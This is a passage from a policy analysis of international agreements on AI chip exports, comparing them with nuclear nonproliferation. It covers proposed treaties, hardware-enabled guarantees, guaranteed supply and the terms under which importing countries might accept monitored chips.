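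Belfield replies that training a frontier model is a physical process that requires huge buildings, expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chipmaking have only one to three. Belfield also argues that the leading governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing new models will provide better evidence of the danger.

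The reply about physical equipment is convincing for the largest training runs, though Belfield concedes that the case would weaken if developers no longer needed such large clusters of chips. The reply about danger is less convincing because governments can agree that a technology is risky without agreeing on what to prohibit. A buyer needs to know what is prohibited before it can judge whether to accept inspection.

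Hatz defends the comparison differently, arguing that it can show which policies are likely to fail even where the two technologies differ. One example in the review is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews conclude that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

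The most important difference for buyers may be that the United States and China have no common understanding on chip exports. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union and the United States belonged to the same group of nuclear suppliers, so a country that disliked the terms could not get better ones by switching from one to the other. As Chinese chips improve, importing countries will be able to use the rivalry between the United States and China to bargain for better terms, which nuclear buyers could rarely do.

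Belfield also anticipates the complaint that rules for chips would divide the world into haves and have-nots, as the NPT did, and that countries such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent them. Belfield replies that American export controls already exist and are likely to last, so an international agreement would at least give excluded countries a way in. This is true for China but less persuasive for a country that could import chips freely until recently, because the agreement would be offering to restore access it had lost. Suppliers can make acceptance rational by improving the offer or by making the alternatives worse, as threats against users of Huawei chips do.

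### Changing the terms

In the illustrative case with q = 0.7, accepting monitored chips is worth 52 and refusing is worth 60. Five changes to the offer could close the gap. The table shows the main term each change would affect and how far that term would have to move if the other terms stayed the same.

| Change to the offer | Main term | Movement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal monitoring of supplier states | S | From 5 to 13 |
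| Guaranteed supply | q | From 0.70 to 0.78 |
| International instead of supplier control | K | From 15 to 7 |
| Managed access | C | From 8 to 0 |
| Shared benefits | V | From 100 to about 111 |

With these numbers, protecting secrets would not be enough to make a country accept monitored chips unless monitoring had no drawbacks at all, but a fairly small improvement in reliability would be enough. The results would differ for a country with more secrets or better alternatives.

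*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most thorough proposal. It would monitor the United States and China as well as the countries that buy from them. This would do more for buyers than President Johnson's 1967 offer or the limited versions of the Additional Protocol that the nuclear-weapon states accepted after 1997. Both opened civil plants to inspectors but exempted weapons programmes. The AI companies whose work causes the most concern run commercial data centres, so inspecting those data centres would reach the activity that other countries fear.

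*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) offers a reason why the two powers might agree, using a model of two blocs racing to build advanced AI. If each bloc values winning at up to 1.5 times the present balance of power, and breaking an agreement first would give it at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, then breaking the agreement is worth at most 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before counting the risk of catastrophe. That is only slightly more than the 1 that each bloc already has. In the paper's calculations, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe during the race could therefore be enough to make both prefer an agreement.

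This model does not include middle powers as players. They would suffer some of the harm from any catastrophe but could not win the race, so they should value a check on the two leaders far more than a check on one another. No check on the leaders exists, and neither leader's government has agreed to one.

**Guaranteed supply.** Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Only countries that met the safety standards of a new International AI Agency could import advanced chips in large numbers. This would give buyers a published standard, which current American licences lack. But nothing in the proposal would oblige anyone to sell, and Article IV of the NPT has shown that permission to import is weaker than a right to be supplied.

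Chatham House suggests that countries offer frontier AI companies some specialised capability in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing. Leicht favours a similar trade, in which countries build data centres quickly in return for access. These contracts would help protect a country from a company that wanted to favour other customers, but would do little if the company's government banned exports, because the ban would override the contract.

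Since 2019, the IAEA has stored reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails. A similar reserve of AI chips would soon be obsolete. A more useful guarantee would be a reserve of computing time in several countries, or a promise that the supplier will never disable chips it has already delivered.

**International control.** Aarne and Petrie describe how to enforce that promise. Each chip could need a regularly renewed operating licence that any one of several major states could sign, so no government could disable the chip alone. Small clusters with slow connections could always be allowed to run, as could approved uses such as running models already judged safe. A country in a dispute might then lose the ability to train new models while its hospitals and banks kept operating, which would greatly limit K.

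The same arrangement would weaken enforcement, because one lenient signatory could keep a violator's chips working. Aarne and Petrie also warn about rules that need unanimous approval to change. A state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could block any fix and become the only state not bound by them.

Proposals aimed at stopping dangerous training can make the problem worse for importers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button", including hardware that could shut down large clusters automatically or remotely. An importing country would want to know who could press it. Giving control to an international agency would help only if the agency were independent, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that every country may not trust any one organisation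 to look deeply into its AI programme. Coe and Vaynman give the same warning about outside monitors, citing American infiltration of the inspectors in Iraq.

**Managed access.** According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a security processor of the kind Aarne and Petrie describe could confirm a claim about a computation without revealing the rest. This is roughly what the factory sensor did for missiles. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, but these still require too much computation for most AI work.

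Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic. Baker argues that if engineers can develop private and affordable checks, the remaining difficulties would be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control. Nearly every country has told inspectors where its nuclear plants are, and the two superpowers even told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, including private verification and proof of what a training run involved. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the available methods by technical feasibility and leaves aside commercial and sovereignty objections, which a buyer's parliament would raise first.

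Supplier states have raised such objections themselves. The United States rejected a plan for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it worried about companies' confidential information (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

Wasil and colleagues also find that the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart attract members by helping them with peaceful technology. Belfield wants the International AI Agency to combine inspection with help in the same way, offering members training, computing equipment and joint projects. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose an exchange closer to the NPT, in which countries would receive subsidised access to the best models and agree not to develop frontier models of their own.

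A country that could never afford a frontier model would give up very little in that exchange, much as Nigeria did in 1968, while Japan or India would give up more. The provider could also withdraw the service from either, so the subsidy would raise V without making supply more certain.

The sums offered so far are small. According to Belfield, Anne Bouverot, the French organiser of the February 2025 Paris AI summit, called beforehand for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. The summit launched a foundation, Current AI, with $400 million. At about $31,000 each, that would buy roughly 13,000 H100s for the whole world, about a quarter of what the diffusion rule would have let Brazil alone import.
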